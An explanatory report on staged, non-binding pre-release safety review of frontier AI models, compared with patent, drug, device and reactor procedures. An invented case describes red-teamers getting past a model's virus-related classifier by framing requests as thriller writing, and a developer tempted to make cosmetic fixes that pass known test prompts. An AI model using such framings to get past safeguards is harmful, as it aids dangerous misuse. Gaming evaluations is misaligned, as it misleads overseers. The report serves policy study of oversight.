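# Staged safety review before an AI model is released, with non-binding feedback

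## What staged review with non-binding feedback is

Staged safety review checks a product in more than one step before its release. A reviewer examines the product and gives the developer a preliminary assessment, the developer makes changes, and then someone makes the final decision on release. The feedback is non-binding when neither the developer nor the final decision-maker has to follow it. Patent offices and the regulators of drugs, medical devices and nuclear reactors have long worked this way. Under the Patent Cooperation Treaty, for example, an applicant gets a written opinion on an invention before any national office decides whether to grant a patent. Recently, governments have begun to test AI models before release and send developers their findings.

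"Non-binding" describes the feedback; the final decision can still be binding. A drug regulator, for example, can give a company advice that binds neither of them, then refuse to approve the drug a year later. The procedure is delicate because the developer is the one who fixes any problems, and it usually loses money with every week of delay.

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) loosely defines frontier models as those that come close to or exceed the average ability of the best existing models and differ from other models in scale, design or mix of capabilities. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (World Internet Conference, 2026) also sets no fixed threshold of size or computing power, so today's frontier models will soon lose that status as more capable ones appear.

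Safeguards are measures that limit what users can get a model to do. Developers train the model to refuse certain requests and add classifiers, smaller AI systems that read requests or answers and block the risky ones. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, for example to obtain instructions for building weapons (*International AI Safety Report 2026*). Red-teaming is testing in which people try to make a system fail so that its developer can fix the flaws. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does a good deal of red-teaming. The AI Safety Institute (2024), as it was then called, reported that in a first round of this work, basic prompts broke models' safeguards immediately and more sophisticated jailbreaks took a couple of hours.

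### The four steps

Tamarack, an invented developer, has a new frontier model called Wren. Tamarack wants to launch it in six weeks and expects to lose customers to a rival for each week of delay.

In the first step, submission, Tamarack gives a government testing institute access to a nearly finished Wren, along with its own test results and a description of the safeguards. The institute also gets a version with the safeguards switched off, so its staff can find out what Wren could do for someone who got past them. Real evaluators also want both versions, and the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists them among the requirements for a good test.

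In the next stage, the preliminary assessment, the institute's red-teamers find that Wren's classifier, which should stop questions about growing dangerous viruses, misses them when the user claims to be writing a thriller set in a laboratory. This approach works in fourteen of forty attempts. The institute reports the problem to Tamarack, calls it serious and suggests retraining the classifier. It could also have advised against release, which Shevlane and colleagues distinguish from advice to adjust the release plan.

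Tamarack then decides how to respond. Its engineers can make a real repair by retraining the classifier on thousands of requests disguised in many ways, which takes three weeks. Or they can make a cosmetic change by blocking the thriller wording, which takes an afternoon. Wren would then pass the same forty prompts but fail when a request is disguised another way. Tamarack may also dispute the finding or ignore it. One revision round is complete when Tamarack sends Wren back.

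In the last step, the institute tests the revised model, partly with disguises that Tamarack has never seen (a held-back test). It then clears Wren, clears it with conditions, or refuses to clear it. If the institute has no power to refuse, it sends a second letter and Tamarack makes the final decision alone.

### The choices inside a design

Two procedures can share all four steps and still work very differently. Eight choices account for most of the difference.

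| Choice | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Who starts the review? | The developer, when it likes; the law, for every product of a kind; the reviewer, with or without notice |
| How specific is the feedback? | A bare "not yet"; the type of flaw; the exact prompts that failed, with a suggested fix |
| How many revision rounds may there be? | One; a fixed number; as many as the developer cares to pay for |
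| Which tests does the reviewer hold back? | None; some; all |
| Does anyone publish the feedback? | Nobody; the reviewer, in summary or in full; the developer, if it chooses |
| Do the same people make the final decision? | Yes; no, colleagues do; no, a separate body or the developer does |
| Can the final decision block release? | Yes; only by attaching conditions; no |
| May the reviewer later change its mind? | Freely; only on new evidence; not on points it has settled |

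The more specific a reviewer's feedback is, the fewer tests it can hold back. Seeing the fourteen prompts that worked would let Tamarack repair the classifier faster, but it would also let Tamarack fake the repair faster. UK AISI keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can game them, but it also wants developers to learn enough to put effective fixes in place. It said it still had to work out with companies how much to share.

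If customers and journalists can read the advice, a developer faces consequences for ignoring it, even though it is non-binding. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a proposal for placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) describe a range of options, from publishing nothing, to stating only that a review took place, to publishing a detailed report. They favour the detailed report. The developer would see it first and could remove sensitive information, but could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable.

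The people who wrote the preliminary assessment know the product best, which is a reason to let them make the final decision. But if Tamarack did exactly what they suggested, refusing approval would amount to admitting that their advice was poor. Non-binding feedback leaves the reviewer free to change its mind if it discovers a jailbreak late, but a developer that cannot rely on the feedback has less reason to spend three weeks acting on it.

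### Two neighbouring arrangements

A single pass-or-fail decision leaves out the preliminary assessment and the revision. The developer learns almost nothing about the test and has no draft finding to negotiate. But if a product has a flaw that could be fixed in a few weeks, the reviewer must either refuse it or approve it as it stands. The distinction from staged review is less clear where a refused developer may apply again. A refusal is then a preliminary assessment with hardly any content, and a persistent developer can still learn about the test from repeated refusals.

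A regulator with the legal power to block a product can still be involved at more than one stage. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) uses the term "approval regulation" for regimes in which a firm cannot legally sell a product until a regulator has explicitly approved it based on tests. One of the paper's models is American aircraft certification, in which the manufacturer consults the regulator on a proposed design and they work out the tests together, well before the binding decision.

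Advisory testing, the other related practice, leads to no clearance. The reviewer tests the product and reports, and the developer decides what to do next. Most AI testing today is of this kind. The AI Safety Institute said in 2024 that it was not a regulator, did not aim to designate any system "safe", did not guarantee that its feedback was accurate, and was not responsible for what developers chose to release. In the United States, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models (CAISI) also works by voluntary arrangement. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of June 2, provides for developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive them. Under the order, this scheme cannot be read as authorising mandatory licensing or preclearance. Private evaluators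 are in an even weaker position. In November 2026, the Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* that the large AI companies can limit these firms' access and dispense with their evaluations. New York State launched its own testing programme that month to inform public officials, but its researchers can study only what companies disclose publicly, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*.

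Few governments seem close to adding the missing step, release clearance. The World Internet Conference looked at public information on 24 countries up to August 2026 and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for risk mitigation and deployment control, a category much broader than release clearance. In November 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced a bill in the US Congress that would generally make release depend on the developer carrying out the National Security Agency's recommendations, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. It is not law. The gap also has a technical reason, since UK AISI judged in its early lessons that the science of testing was too immature to support certification. People who present drug regulation as a model for AI are therefore relying on a procedure that ends in a clearance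 decision, which AI testing mostly lacks.

### The case for feedback and the worry about it

The simplest argument for early feedback is that flaws are easiest to fix before release. Tamarack can retrain a classifier in private, before customers have built products on Wren and before anybody has used the jailbreak. This argument is stronger for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because the company cannot recall the copies. A company that runs a model on its own servers can still patch it after release, although the flaw may already have caused harm.

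A second argument is that developers are likely to disclose more before anything is decided, because an awkward fact that would defeat an application at the final stage can still be addressed at the preliminary one. This is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. Charnock and colleagues note that developers may worry that assessors will uncover improprieties that bring reputational or legal trouble. They propose clear procedures for publication, redaction and legally compelled disclosure, which suggests that developers are partly worried about where the information goes afterwards. Making a finding preliminary does little to ease that worry if the reviewer can pass the file to a prosecutor or the press.

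However, a developer that receives feedback may learn to pass the tests without making the model safer. Shevlane and colleagues warned that once developers train a model to pass a safety evaluation, the evaluation no longer indicates risk. They compared deliberate cheating to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars met pollution limits under test conditions but exceeded them on the road. The same problem can arise by accident when test questions leak into a model's training text. They suggested that developers and auditors keep some tests private, and that changes to training address the underlying fault instead of the score.

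Developers can also bargain over the feedback, because a preliminary assessment is still a draft. Tamarack can argue that thriller writers are harmless, that fourteen in forty is within the normal range, or that a narrower fix will do for now and a better one will follow after launch. These arguments may be honest, but the launch date gives Tamarack a reason to make them. It also limits the reviewer's time. UK AISI planned to spend several weeks on its deepest tests. A 30-day window has room for one such round and little time for a second, so the reviewer may never find out whether the revision was real. Shevlane and colleagues advised developers not to make firm promises to customers or investors about release dates.

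### The two errors

A reviewer can go wrong by clearing a flawed product or by blocking a sound one. The harm from clearing a flawed product can be terrible and obvious. Salvador describes a 1937 American case in which a drug company's own laboratory checked a liquid medicine for flavour, appearance and fragrance, and cleared it without anyone having tested it for toxicity. The medicine contained a poison used as antifreeze, and more than a hundred people died. The harm from blocking a sound product is harder to notice, because the people who would have benefited seldom know what they missed. Delaying a sound product is a partial form of the same error.

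With a single test, a stricter pass mark lets through fewer flawed models but fails more sound ones. Feedback can lead developers to change the models themselves. In an invented example, 100 models come up for review and 20 have a serious flaw. The test catches 16 of the 20 and wrongly fails 8 of the 80 sound ones. After feedback, the developers of those 8 clear up the misunderstanding. Of the 16 caught models, 12 get a real repair, and 4 get a cosmetic change that lets them pass the final test with the flaw still there.

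| Arrangement | Flawed models released | Sound models blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 20 | 0 |
| One test, refusal final | 4 | 8 |
| Feedback, then a decision that can block | 8 | 0 |
| Feedback, no power to block | 8 | 0 |

Compared with a final refusal, feedback doubles the number of flawed releases, but it also allows the release of 8 sound models and 12 repaired ones that a refusal would have blocked. Compared with no review, it removes more than half of the flawed releases. So the same feedback can look like a weakness in a strict regime but the main protection in a voluntary one. The figures in the last row are also the least reliable, because they assume that developers revise just as diligently when nobody can block the release. If the launch date leads them to make only 4 real repairs, 16 flawed models are released after a government test, which may give people unwarranted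 confidence in them. Shevlane and colleagues list such misplaced trust among the limitations of model evaluation.

The value of staged review therefore depends on how many of the revisions are real repairs. Written rules can establish what a reviewer may do and what a developer must answer, but not how either behaves. Theory can show which behaviour is advantageous under stated assumptions, such as a given cost of delay. Patent and drug records cover real applicants with real money at stake, but reviewers do not give feedback at random, so a product that went through three rounds may have been worse to begin with. Experiments on reused tests avoid that problem and can measure how far a score drifts from the quality it should track, although the participants usually have no product to launch. The AI cases are closest to the question, but they are few, and much of what outsiders know about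 them comes from the developers and reviewers who took part.

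## The written rules of patent offices

A patent claim is a numbered sentence that lists the features a product must have to fall under the patent. Each added feature narrows the claim, because a product infringes only if it has every listed feature.

A patent office reviews a text, which the applicant revises by rewriting. An examiner can compare the old claim with the new one and see exactly what changed, whereas changes between two versions of an AI model cannot be read as directly. Several patent procedures give the applicant a preliminary view and then a chance to revise, but they differ in who makes the final decision and how many times the applicant may try again.

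### Examination under the Patent Cooperation Treaty

An inventor who wants protection in thirty countries can file one application under the Patent Cooperation Treaty (PCT) and put off dealing with thirty patent offices. The treaty does not grant patents, but it offers an optional review called international preliminary examination. Under Article 33(1), the review aims to give a "preliminary and non-binding opinion" on whether the claimed invention appears to be new, to involve an inventive step (meaning that it is not obvious), and to be usable in industry. This wording comes from the *PCT International Search and Preliminary Examination Guidelines*, the handbook of WIPO, the United Nations agency that administers the treaty.

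Before the applicant asks for an examination, a patent office searches for prior art, the earlier documents that may show an invention to be old or obvious, and sends the applicant the results with a first written opinion. An applicant who wants the full examination then files a request, called a demand. The examining office normally begins with a top-up search for documents that have become available since the first search, unless it thinks another search would not be useful.

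Article 34 entitles the applicant to at least one written opinion before the final report, unless the examiner has no objections or observations. The treaty regulations, published by WIPO, require the opinion to give full reasons and invite a reply. The applicant normally has two months, and always at least one, to amend the claims, argue that the examiner is wrong, or both. The examiner may ignore amendments that arrive after work on the report has begun.

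Applicants are guaranteed one written opinion, but the opinion from the search stage usually counts as the first opinion of the examination, so many have used up their guarantee by the time the examination starts. WIPO notes that applicants will therefore usually have to send their amendments with the demand. The examiner should issue a further opinion if the top-up search finds documents that support a new objection. Otherwise the examiner may choose to issue one, but only if there is enough time, the office has the resources and the applicant is trying to meet the objections.

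American practice leaves even less room for exchange between applicant and examiner. *Preparation of the Written Opinion of the International Preliminary Examining Authority*, a chapter of the US Patent and Trademark Office's manual for examiners, says that examiners should normally issue only one opinion, even when objections are outstanding. The applicant has two months to reply, or one if the longer period might make the report late, and the office grants no extensions. Between the opinion and the report, the applicant may have one interview with the examiner, in person or by telephone, and the examiner can agree to more if they seem helpful. Outside these interviews, an applicant who amends a claim may not learn what the examiner thinks of the new version until the final report, when it can no longer be changed under this procedure.

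National offices then decide whether to protect the invention, and Article 33(5) lets each member state apply additional or different criteria. The opinion is non-binding because the office that wrote it has no patent to grant or refuse. Its examiners therefore never have to choose between making a sound decision and staying consistent with their own earlier advice. The weakness is that an applicant who expects national examiners to review everything again can leave an objection unanswered and argue about it later in each country.

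### A claim before and after the opinion

In an invented example, a small company applies for a patent on a travel cup. Its first claim reads: "A drinking cup with a lid, the lid carrying a patch that changes colour with temperature." The searching office finds an old catalogue with a picture of a soup mug whose lid has a dot that turns red when hot. Every feature of the claim is in the catalogue, so the office concludes in its written opinion that the invention is not new.

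Page six of the application describes a variant in which the patch lines the drinking spout, so it touches the liquid and shows the temperature of the drink instead of the lid. The company files a demand and amends the claim to read "A drinking cup with a lid that has a spout, the spout being lined with a patch that changes colour with temperature." It sends a replacement sheet and explains the change in a letter that cites page six. The examiner finds no document that suggests moving the dot into a spout, and the report is favourable on all three questions. One national office grants the patent, but another refuses it because its own search finds a teapot with heat-sensitive paint in the spout.

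To get this result, the company gave up some protection. Rivals may now sell cups with a patch anywhere else on the lid, which the first claim would have prevented. The company could have tried to give up less by adding only that the lid is green. The soup mug's lid was white, so the claim would have been literally new, but it would have failed on inventive step because choosing a green lid is obvious. This second criterion is patent law's main protection against cosmetic changes, but it depends on the examiner's judgement. A cleverer applicant will look for a feature that sounds technical and that every rival would have to use anyway. Adding such a feature can get the claim past the examiner while giving up almost nothing.

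### Ordinary examination in the United States

A US examiner can refuse an ordinary patent application. The examiner searches the prior art and sends the applicant an "office action", a letter that sets out which claims fail and why. The first office action is normally non-final. The applicant replies with amendments, arguments or both, and the examiner reconsiders. If the claims still fail, the next letter is usually a final rejection. WIPO's *Appendix R Patent Rules*, which reproduces the US regulations, covers the reply to a non-final action, then reconsideration, then final rejection, followed immediately by the request for continued examination.

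A final rejection means roughly that the applicant has used up the rounds of examination covered by the last fee. The applicant can then appeal, but no longer has a general right to amend the claims. The applicant can also pay another fee to request continued examination, with a new amendment or argument. The examiner then withdraws the finality of the rejection and examines the claims again. If this round also ends in a final rejection, the applicant can pay for another.

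The first office action works much like a preliminary assessment, though nobody calls it non-binding. The examiner may drop an objection after hearing the applicant's arguments, or raise a new one against an amended claim. Unlike in the treaty's procedure, the same examiner gives the opinion and makes the decision, so an applicant who ignores the opinion can expect a refusal.

Unlimited rounds suit applicants who can wait, as many patent applicants can. Some benefit from delay because they have not yet decided which version of the invention to sell. Tamarack loses customers with every week of delay, so a right to unlimited rounds would be much less useful to it. It would want to finish in one round, and would be tempted to offer whatever change seemed most likely to end the review.

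### The Board's guidance on amended claims

The Patent Trial and Appeal Board, a tribunal inside the US patent office, hears challenges to patents the office has already granted, typically from companies that do not want to be sued over them. During such a trial, the patent owner may file a motion to amend, which offers substitute claims in place of the challenged ones. Usually the owner wants the substitutes only if the Board finds the original claims invalid. Although the patent is already in force, the Board must approve the substitute claims before they take effect, so the trial serves as a pre-release review of those claims.

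In October 2018 the patent office proposed that the Board should give a preliminary decision on every such motion. Some commenters worried that an automatic decision would discourage the parties from settling. The pilot programme that began in March 2019 therefore left the choice to the owner, who could ask for "preliminary guidance" when filing the motion and could revise the motion once. The *Notice Regarding a New Pilot Program Concerning Motion To Amend Practice*, published in the Federal Register, the US government's official gazette, gives the following typical timetable for an owner who asks for guidance and then revises.

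| Week of the trial | Step |
|---|---|
| 12 | The owner files the motion and requests guidance |
| 24 | The challenger files its opposition |
| 28 at the latest | The Board gives its guidance |
| 30 | The owner files a revised motion |
| 36 | The challenger opposes the revised motion |
| 39 | The owner replies |
| 42 | The challenger answers the reply |
| 43 | The Board holds an oral hearing |
| 52 | The Board issues its final decision |

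The Board must give its guidance within four weeks. If it takes the full four weeks, the owner has about two weeks to use the guidance in a revised claim. The 2018 proposal would have allowed a month. The owner can start work earlier, since the challenger's objections are known from week 24, but has only those two weeks to respond to the Board's own view.

The Board normally gives its guidance in a short paper, but may give it orally in a conference call. The guidance deals only with the substitute claims. It covers whether there is a "reasonable likelihood" that the owner has shown that the motion meets the formal requirements, for instance that the substitutes add nothing new, and whether there is a reasonable likelihood that the challenger has shown the substitutes to be unpatentable. In its final decision, the Board has more evidence and applies a stricter test, the preponderance of the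 evidence, under which a party must show that its point is more likely true than not. A substitute claim can therefore look sound in the guidance and fail in the decision even if the Board assessed it carefully both times.

In a dispute between Galderma and the patent owner Medytox, the Board read the wording of Medytox's amended claims one way in its guidance and another way in its final decision, which held the claims unpatentable. In 2023 the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, ruled that the change was neither arbitrary nor unlawful. *Federal Circuit*, a note by the law firm Akin Gump, attributes the Board's freedom to change its reading to the different standards at each stage and the fuller record at the end. Fair procedure still requires the Board to tell the parties if it changes its position and let them respond, as another firm, Finnegan (2023),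 explained. An owner who relies on favourable guidance has no further protection against a reversal. Neither side can appeal against the guidance or ask the Board to rehear it.

The challenger has a right to respond at every stage, which may be the most valuable part of the design. It can attack the revised claims with new evidence, and it has a financial reason to expose an amendment that changes the wording but leaves the problem in place. If the owner does nothing after the guidance, the challenger may still comment on the guidance but can't add new evidence. AI testing normally has nobody in this position. A government institute may be diligent, but it doesn't risk losing a lawsuit if it misses a superficial change.

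The owner may file one revised motion without asking permission. It must respond to a problem that the Board or the challenger has raised, and it must contain at least one new substitute claim. It replaces the first motion entirely, so an owner may carry over some of the earlier substitutes but cannot keep the first set in reserve in case the second fails. Some critics of the pilot feared that owners would use the extra round to add cost and delay, or would hold back their serious amendments until the second attempt. The patent office answered that it might change or end the programme if experience showed this was happening. Because the owner gives up the first set, the second attempt carries some risk, although an owner can still open with a weak motion to see what the Board thinks.

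### The 2024 rule and its use in 2026

USPTO's *Motion To Amend Practice and Procedures in Trial Proceedings* (2024) proposed in March 2024 to make the two options permanent. The office received six comments, none of which opposed this change. The final version, USPTO's *Rules Governing Motion To Amend Practice and Procedures in Trial Proceedings* (2024), took effect on 18 October. The text of the rule does not include the four-week deadline, but the office kept the pilot's timetable as its default. When the Board issues guidance, it may now consider whether the parties need more time. After one commenter complained that the draft gave the challenger no final response to the owner's reply, the office added one.

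The rule also addresses a weakness of any review that relies on an opponent. If the challenger settles or argues poorly, nobody properly tests the amended claims. The Federal Circuit had criticised the office for depending heavily on the two sides. The new rule gives the Board wider power to raise its own objections, which it can announce in the guidance. The Board can also ask a patent examiner to search for prior art if nobody opposes the motion or if the opposition's case on prior art is deficient. It had a narrower power to request such searches under the pilot, but had never used it by September 2024.

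The procedure still appears to be in force. CustomsMobile's *Inter Partes Review*, a table of contents of the trial regulations last checked for updates on 30 May 2026, lists the section on amending patents. The office proposed major changes to trials in October 2025, but according to Finnegan's *Recent USPTO Announcements* (2025), the changes concern which trials may begin.

The guidance has probably become rarer since 2024, mainly because owners can ask for it only once a trial has begun, and fewer challenges now get that far. Under the pilot, up to March 2023, owners filed motions to amend in 264 trials and requested guidance in 232 of them, as USPTO reported. The share of petitions that led to a trial fell from 68% in the 2024 fiscal year to 42% in the 2026 fiscal year to date, according to Fish & Richardson's *Post-Grant Report*. Many challengers have moved to a different procedure,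 the re-examination of a patent by the office's examiners, according to Baker Botts' *Estoppel Considerations In Post-Grant Proceedings* (2026). In November 2026 the office's director handed the decision on which trials begin back to the Board's judges, but patent lawyers doubt that this will change the number of proceedings much, as Kass (2026) reported in *Squires' PTAB Handover May Have Limited Effect On Filings*.

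### The bar on new matter

In all three procedures, the most important restriction on changes is that an applicant may rewrite the claims only with material that was in the application on the day of filing. Anything else is "new matter". In the travel cup example, the company could move the patch into the spout because page six already described it. If its engineers discovered a month after filing that a mixture of two dyes made the patch readable in the dark, they could not add this to the application, even if it would help answer the examiner's objection. They would have to file a new application, with a later date.

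The bar on later additions exists because an examiner compares an invention with what the public knew before the filing date. An applicant who could add ideas after that date would get credit for having had them earlier. Under the American rules, as published on FindLaw, a change submitted after the filing date does not become part of the original disclosure, even if the examiner has not yet looked at the application.

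Offices enforce the bar on new matter partly through paperwork. An applicant under the treaty must accompany each replacement sheet with a letter that points out the differences and shows where the original application supports them. If a sheet contains new matter, an American examiner disregards that part and considers the rest. The Board is stricter, since substitute claims may not be broader than the originals and must respond to an objection in the trial. It also presumes that one substitute is enough for each challenged claim.

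These limits reduce the work in a second round of review. The examiner has had a description of the whole invention from the start, and the revised claim can only cover part of that invention. A feature moved from the description into a claim may still need its own search, but the applicant cannot switch to a different invention and have the first examination count towards it.

An AI developer can come back with something close to a different product, but it can also make a change that is very close to narrowing a patent claim. In the earlier example, a testing institute found that users could get past the classifier on Tamarack's model, Wren, by claiming to write a thriller. Suppose that Tamarack leaves the old classifier running and adds a second one that can only block. Every reply is now either an answer that Wren would have given before or a refusal. The institute's earlier results remain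 a good guide to the worst that Wren can do, so its staff can concentrate on whether the new classifier works and whether it blocks too many harmless requests.

Replacing the old classifier is a different kind of change, because the new one may let through requests that the old one caught. Retraining Wren itself is a larger change. It can alter behaviour unrelated to the complaint, and the institute cannot find the alteration by comparing the numbers that make up the old and new models. A strict bar on new matter would forbid retraining after submission, which would be a bad rule for AI because some flaws lie in the model, and a filter hides them without fixing them.

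The patent office's treatment of the two-dye patch suggests a milder rule. A developer that only adds a filter would stay in the same review, while a developer that retrains the model would repeat every test whose result the retraining could have changed. This is sound as far as safety goes, but it gives a developer in a hurry a reason to choose the filter even when retraining is the real fix. A reviewer could reduce this effect by agreeing in advance on a short set of repeat tests, but might then miss unexpected changes.

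The covering letter would be easier to borrow. Tamarack could list everything it changed since the last round, explain why, and give a digital fingerprint of each version so that the institute knows which one it is testing. The letter would be less useful than in a patent case, because an examiner can check an applicant's letter against the application, while the institute would have to take much of Tamarack's account of its training on trust.

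The rules also leave much to the judgment of examiners, judges and applicants. A WIPO examiner's handbook can make further opinions depend on an applicant's "effort", but examiners decide by habit how much effort to expect. The bar on new matter stops applicants from adding to the invention but still lets them give up as little as possible. The Medytox ruling established that the Board may depart from its guidance, but records of decisions and studies of examiners at work are needed to show how often judges refuse a claim after telling its owner that it looks acceptable.

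## The written rules of drug, device and reactor regulators

Drug and device regulators give most of their early advice while a company is still planning its tests, because a badly designed test can take a long time to correct. A drug company that finds out its main trial measured the wrong thing may need years and thousands more patients to put it right, whereas a patent applicant can rewrite a claim in an afternoon. Drug and device regulators also generally refuse to comment in advance on whether finished results are good enough. Reactor regulators work differently because they can examine a design on paper years before anyone starts building.

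### Asking about a medical device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether new medical devices may go on sale. Before applying, a company can ask the agency for advice through its Q-Submission programme. *Requests for Feedback and Meetings for Medical Device Submissions* (2025) describes the current procedure. The main kind of request, the Pre-Submission, is voluntary. The FDA estimates that preparing a Q-Submission takes 137 hours on average.

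Suppose a company has invented a skin patch that measures blood sugar without a needle, and plans to compare it with finger-prick tests in 150 adults over two weeks. The company can ask whether the FDA accepts this comparison and whether two weeks is long enough. It should not ask whether the FDA will approve the patch, or ask the agency to design the study. It also can't send in finished results to find out whether they would pass, although it may ask how to interpret a confusing preliminary result. The FDA recommends no more than four substantial topics and seven to ten questions, partly because the answer to one question can change the answer to another.

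The ban on reviewing data in advance prevents the most obvious abuse, in which a company sends in its results, hears which ones look weak and then chooses a more flattering analysis. That would make the application look stronger without improving the patch. Advice about the test is harder to exploit, because a company that knows which comparison the FDA wants still has to run it, and the patch still has to give the right readings.

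The FDA has 15 days to check that a request is complete. If something is missing, the count of days restarts when the company supplies it. The written reply is due by day 70, and at least five days before any meeting. Meetings typically take place between days 70 and 75 and last an hour, and a company that is satisfied with the written reply can cancel. The company cannot expect the reviewers' view on new material at the meeting, because they will not have had time to study it. The company sends draft minutes within 15 days of the meeting, and the FDA may correct them. The written reply and the final minutes form the official record, and the minutes include any remaining disagreement about what the two sides settled.

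The company doesn't have to follow the advice, but if it takes another approach, its application should explain why. The agency has promised more consistency than the patent judges in the Medytox case had to show. FDA intends its feedback to stand as long as the application matches what the company described and no important new issue of safety or effectiveness has emerged. Such issues include evidence of a new risk and a significant change to the device that affects its safety or effectiveness. When FDA does change its advice, it says it will acknowledge the change, document its reasons and get a manager's agreement. All of this is a statement of intent in a guidance document that gives companies no legal rights.

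The promise also has limits. The advice covers only the questions in the request, so if the patch company never asks about skin irritation, it can't treat the FDA's silence as agreement that no test is needed. Advice on an important part of a study's design can become outdated, so if the study hasn't started after a year, the company should check that the advice still holds.

Companies can keep asking for advice after they apply. With premarket approval, the route for the riskiest devices, a company can request a meeting within 100 days, and the FDA must first list in writing the deficiencies it has found so far. If the FDA later puts an application on hold, the company can ask about its plan to fix the problems. The agency aims to reply within 21 days if the company asks within 60 days of the hold letter, and within 70 days if it asks later. This rewards companies for asking while the reviewers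 still remember the file. But the FDA will not check a finished response before the company formally submits it, and asking for advice does not extend the deadline for that response.

Devices can also change after the final decision. A company may include in its application a "predetermined change control plan" describing changes it expects to make later, and the FDA strongly recommends asking for feedback on the plan before submitting it. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. Tamarack and the testing institute could use such a plan to agree on which kinds of retraining are acceptable and which tests must follow each one, though it would be less useful for an unexpected flaw.

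### Drug applications and the complete response letter

Companies usually test a new drug on people in three phases. Phase 2 tries it on a modest number of patients, and phase 3 supplies most of the evidence for approval. The FDA offers a meeting at the end of phase 2, when the company has some results but has not yet paid for its largest trials. The agency must by law grant any reasonable written request to meet about the design of these trials, according to FDA's *Special Protocol Assessment* (2018).

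The rules for the application itself are in *FDA Action on Applications and Abbreviated Applications*, part of the eCFR, the US government's online copy of federal regulations. The FDA has 60 days to decide whether an application is complete enough to review. If the FDA decides it isn't, the company can ask for an informal conference and then insist on a review. The first review cycle lasts 180 days unless the agency and the company agree to change it.

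FDA staff must make every reasonable effort to tell the company promptly about problems that are easy to correct, such as gaps in the manufacturing information, so that the company can fix them before the review cycle ends. For new chemical compounds and major new uses of existing drugs, the FDA also offers a meeting after about 90 days to discuss the deficiencies found so far. The FDA usually waits until the end of the review to raise major scientific problems, because managers as well as reviewers need to consider the whole application first.

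If the FDA decides not to approve the application in its present form, it sends a "complete response letter". The letter must describe all the specific deficiencies the agency has identified and, when possible, recommend what the company could do about them. But if the data are inadequate, the FDA may send the letter before inspecting the factory or reviewing the label, so a company that fixes every deficiency in the letter could still face new objections in the next round.

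Until 2008 the FDA sent separate letters for "approvable" and "not approvable" applications. The FDA's *Complete Response Letter Final Rule* replaced both with a single letter. The old names gave a company a rough idea of how close it was to approval. It now has to work this out from the list of deficiencies, though it can also meet the reviewers to discuss the remaining steps.

A company that receives the letter has three choices. It can withdraw the application and still apply again later. It can ask for a formal hearing on whether the FDA has grounds to refuse. The agency then has 60 days to either approve the drug or confirm the refusal and offer the hearing. Or the company can address all the deficiencies and resubmit, which starts a new review cycle of two months for a minor resubmission or six months for a larger one. The regulations set no maximum number of resubmissions. If the company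 does nothing for a year, the FDA may treat the application as withdrawn, but it will grant any reasonable request for more time.

The letter is therefore both a decision and feedback. The company may not sell the drug, but it gets a list of repairs and can resubmit. The length of the next review cycle also affects how it responds. If a drug would bring in $1 million a day, six months of review costs the company more than $180 million in sales, not counting the time spent preparing the resubmission. The company has a strong reason to resubmit quickly, but a cosmetic change that fails would add another six months. The prospect of delay encourages a real repair only if the company believes that the reviewers can recognise a cosmetic one.

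Outsiders used to learn about these letters mainly from what companies chose to tell investors. The FDA now has a database of them but was still revising its disclosure policy in early September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA complete response letters dataset* (2026).

### When the agency commits itself

A drug company can ask the FDA for a stronger promise about a single study. In a special protocol assessment, the two sides try to agree on the study's design and size before it begins. Companies can request one for trials that will provide the main evidence that a drug works, and for certain other studies, such as tests of whether a drug causes cancer in animals. The FDA normally replies within 45 days. If the company sends unsolicited revisions during that time, the FDA ordinarily treats the request as withdrawn and starts a new 45-day period for the revised version.

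The agreement covers the critical parts of the protocol, the written plan for the study. These parts set out which patients may enter, what dose they get, what outcome the company will measure and how it will analyse the results. Once the study has begun, the law allows changes only if the company agrees in writing or the director of the responsible FDA division determines that a "substantial scientific issue" essential to judging the drug's safety or effectiveness has come to light. The FDA's examples are new doubts about whether the agreed outcome matters to patients, safety problems in the same class of drugs, and the discovery that the company's request contained false statements. The director must first tell the company in writing and offer a meeting. A company also loses the FDA's commitment if it departs from the protocol in substance.

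If the FDA and the company cannot agree, the FDA sends a "no agreement" letter. The company may revise the protocol, ask for a meeting or run the trial anyway. If it runs the trial without agreement, the FDA will still review the results and can approve the drug if the evidence is good enough.

From 1997 to 2016, the FDA's drug centre made more than 1,000 special protocol assessment agreements and rescinded fewer than 1% of them. The agency can keep its agreement about a trial and still refuse the drug because the trial failed, the factory was inadequate or another part of the application was weak. Reversals can also do serious harm, even though they are rare. FDA Law Blog's *FDA Revises Guidance on Special Protocol Assessments, Attempts to Reduce Uncertainty* argued that every rescinded agreement makes the procedure less valuable, particularly when the study is complete or nearly so.

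The FDA can safely make this commitment because it agrees only to how the drug will be tested, not to the result. The company knows exactly how the agency will measure success, which would be dangerous if it could shape the product to fit the measurement. It can't easily do this in a trial, because it must enrol new patients and knowing the protocol does not make a useless drug work. Tamarack, however, could simply block any test prompts it knew in advance. An AI testing institute could still commit to the kinds of misuse it will test, the number of attempts and the failure rate it will accept, if it writes fresh prompts for the final test.

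### Scientific advice in Europe

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) offers companies advice at any stage of a drug's development. The company sends its questions with its own proposed answers, according to EMA's *Scientific advice and protocol assistance*. It can ask, for example, whether a study includes enough patients or compares the drug with the right alternative, but it cannot ask whether its phase 3 results are adequate for approval. Similarly, it can ask whether its plan for setting quality limits on the finished medicine is acceptable, but not whether the limits themselves are.

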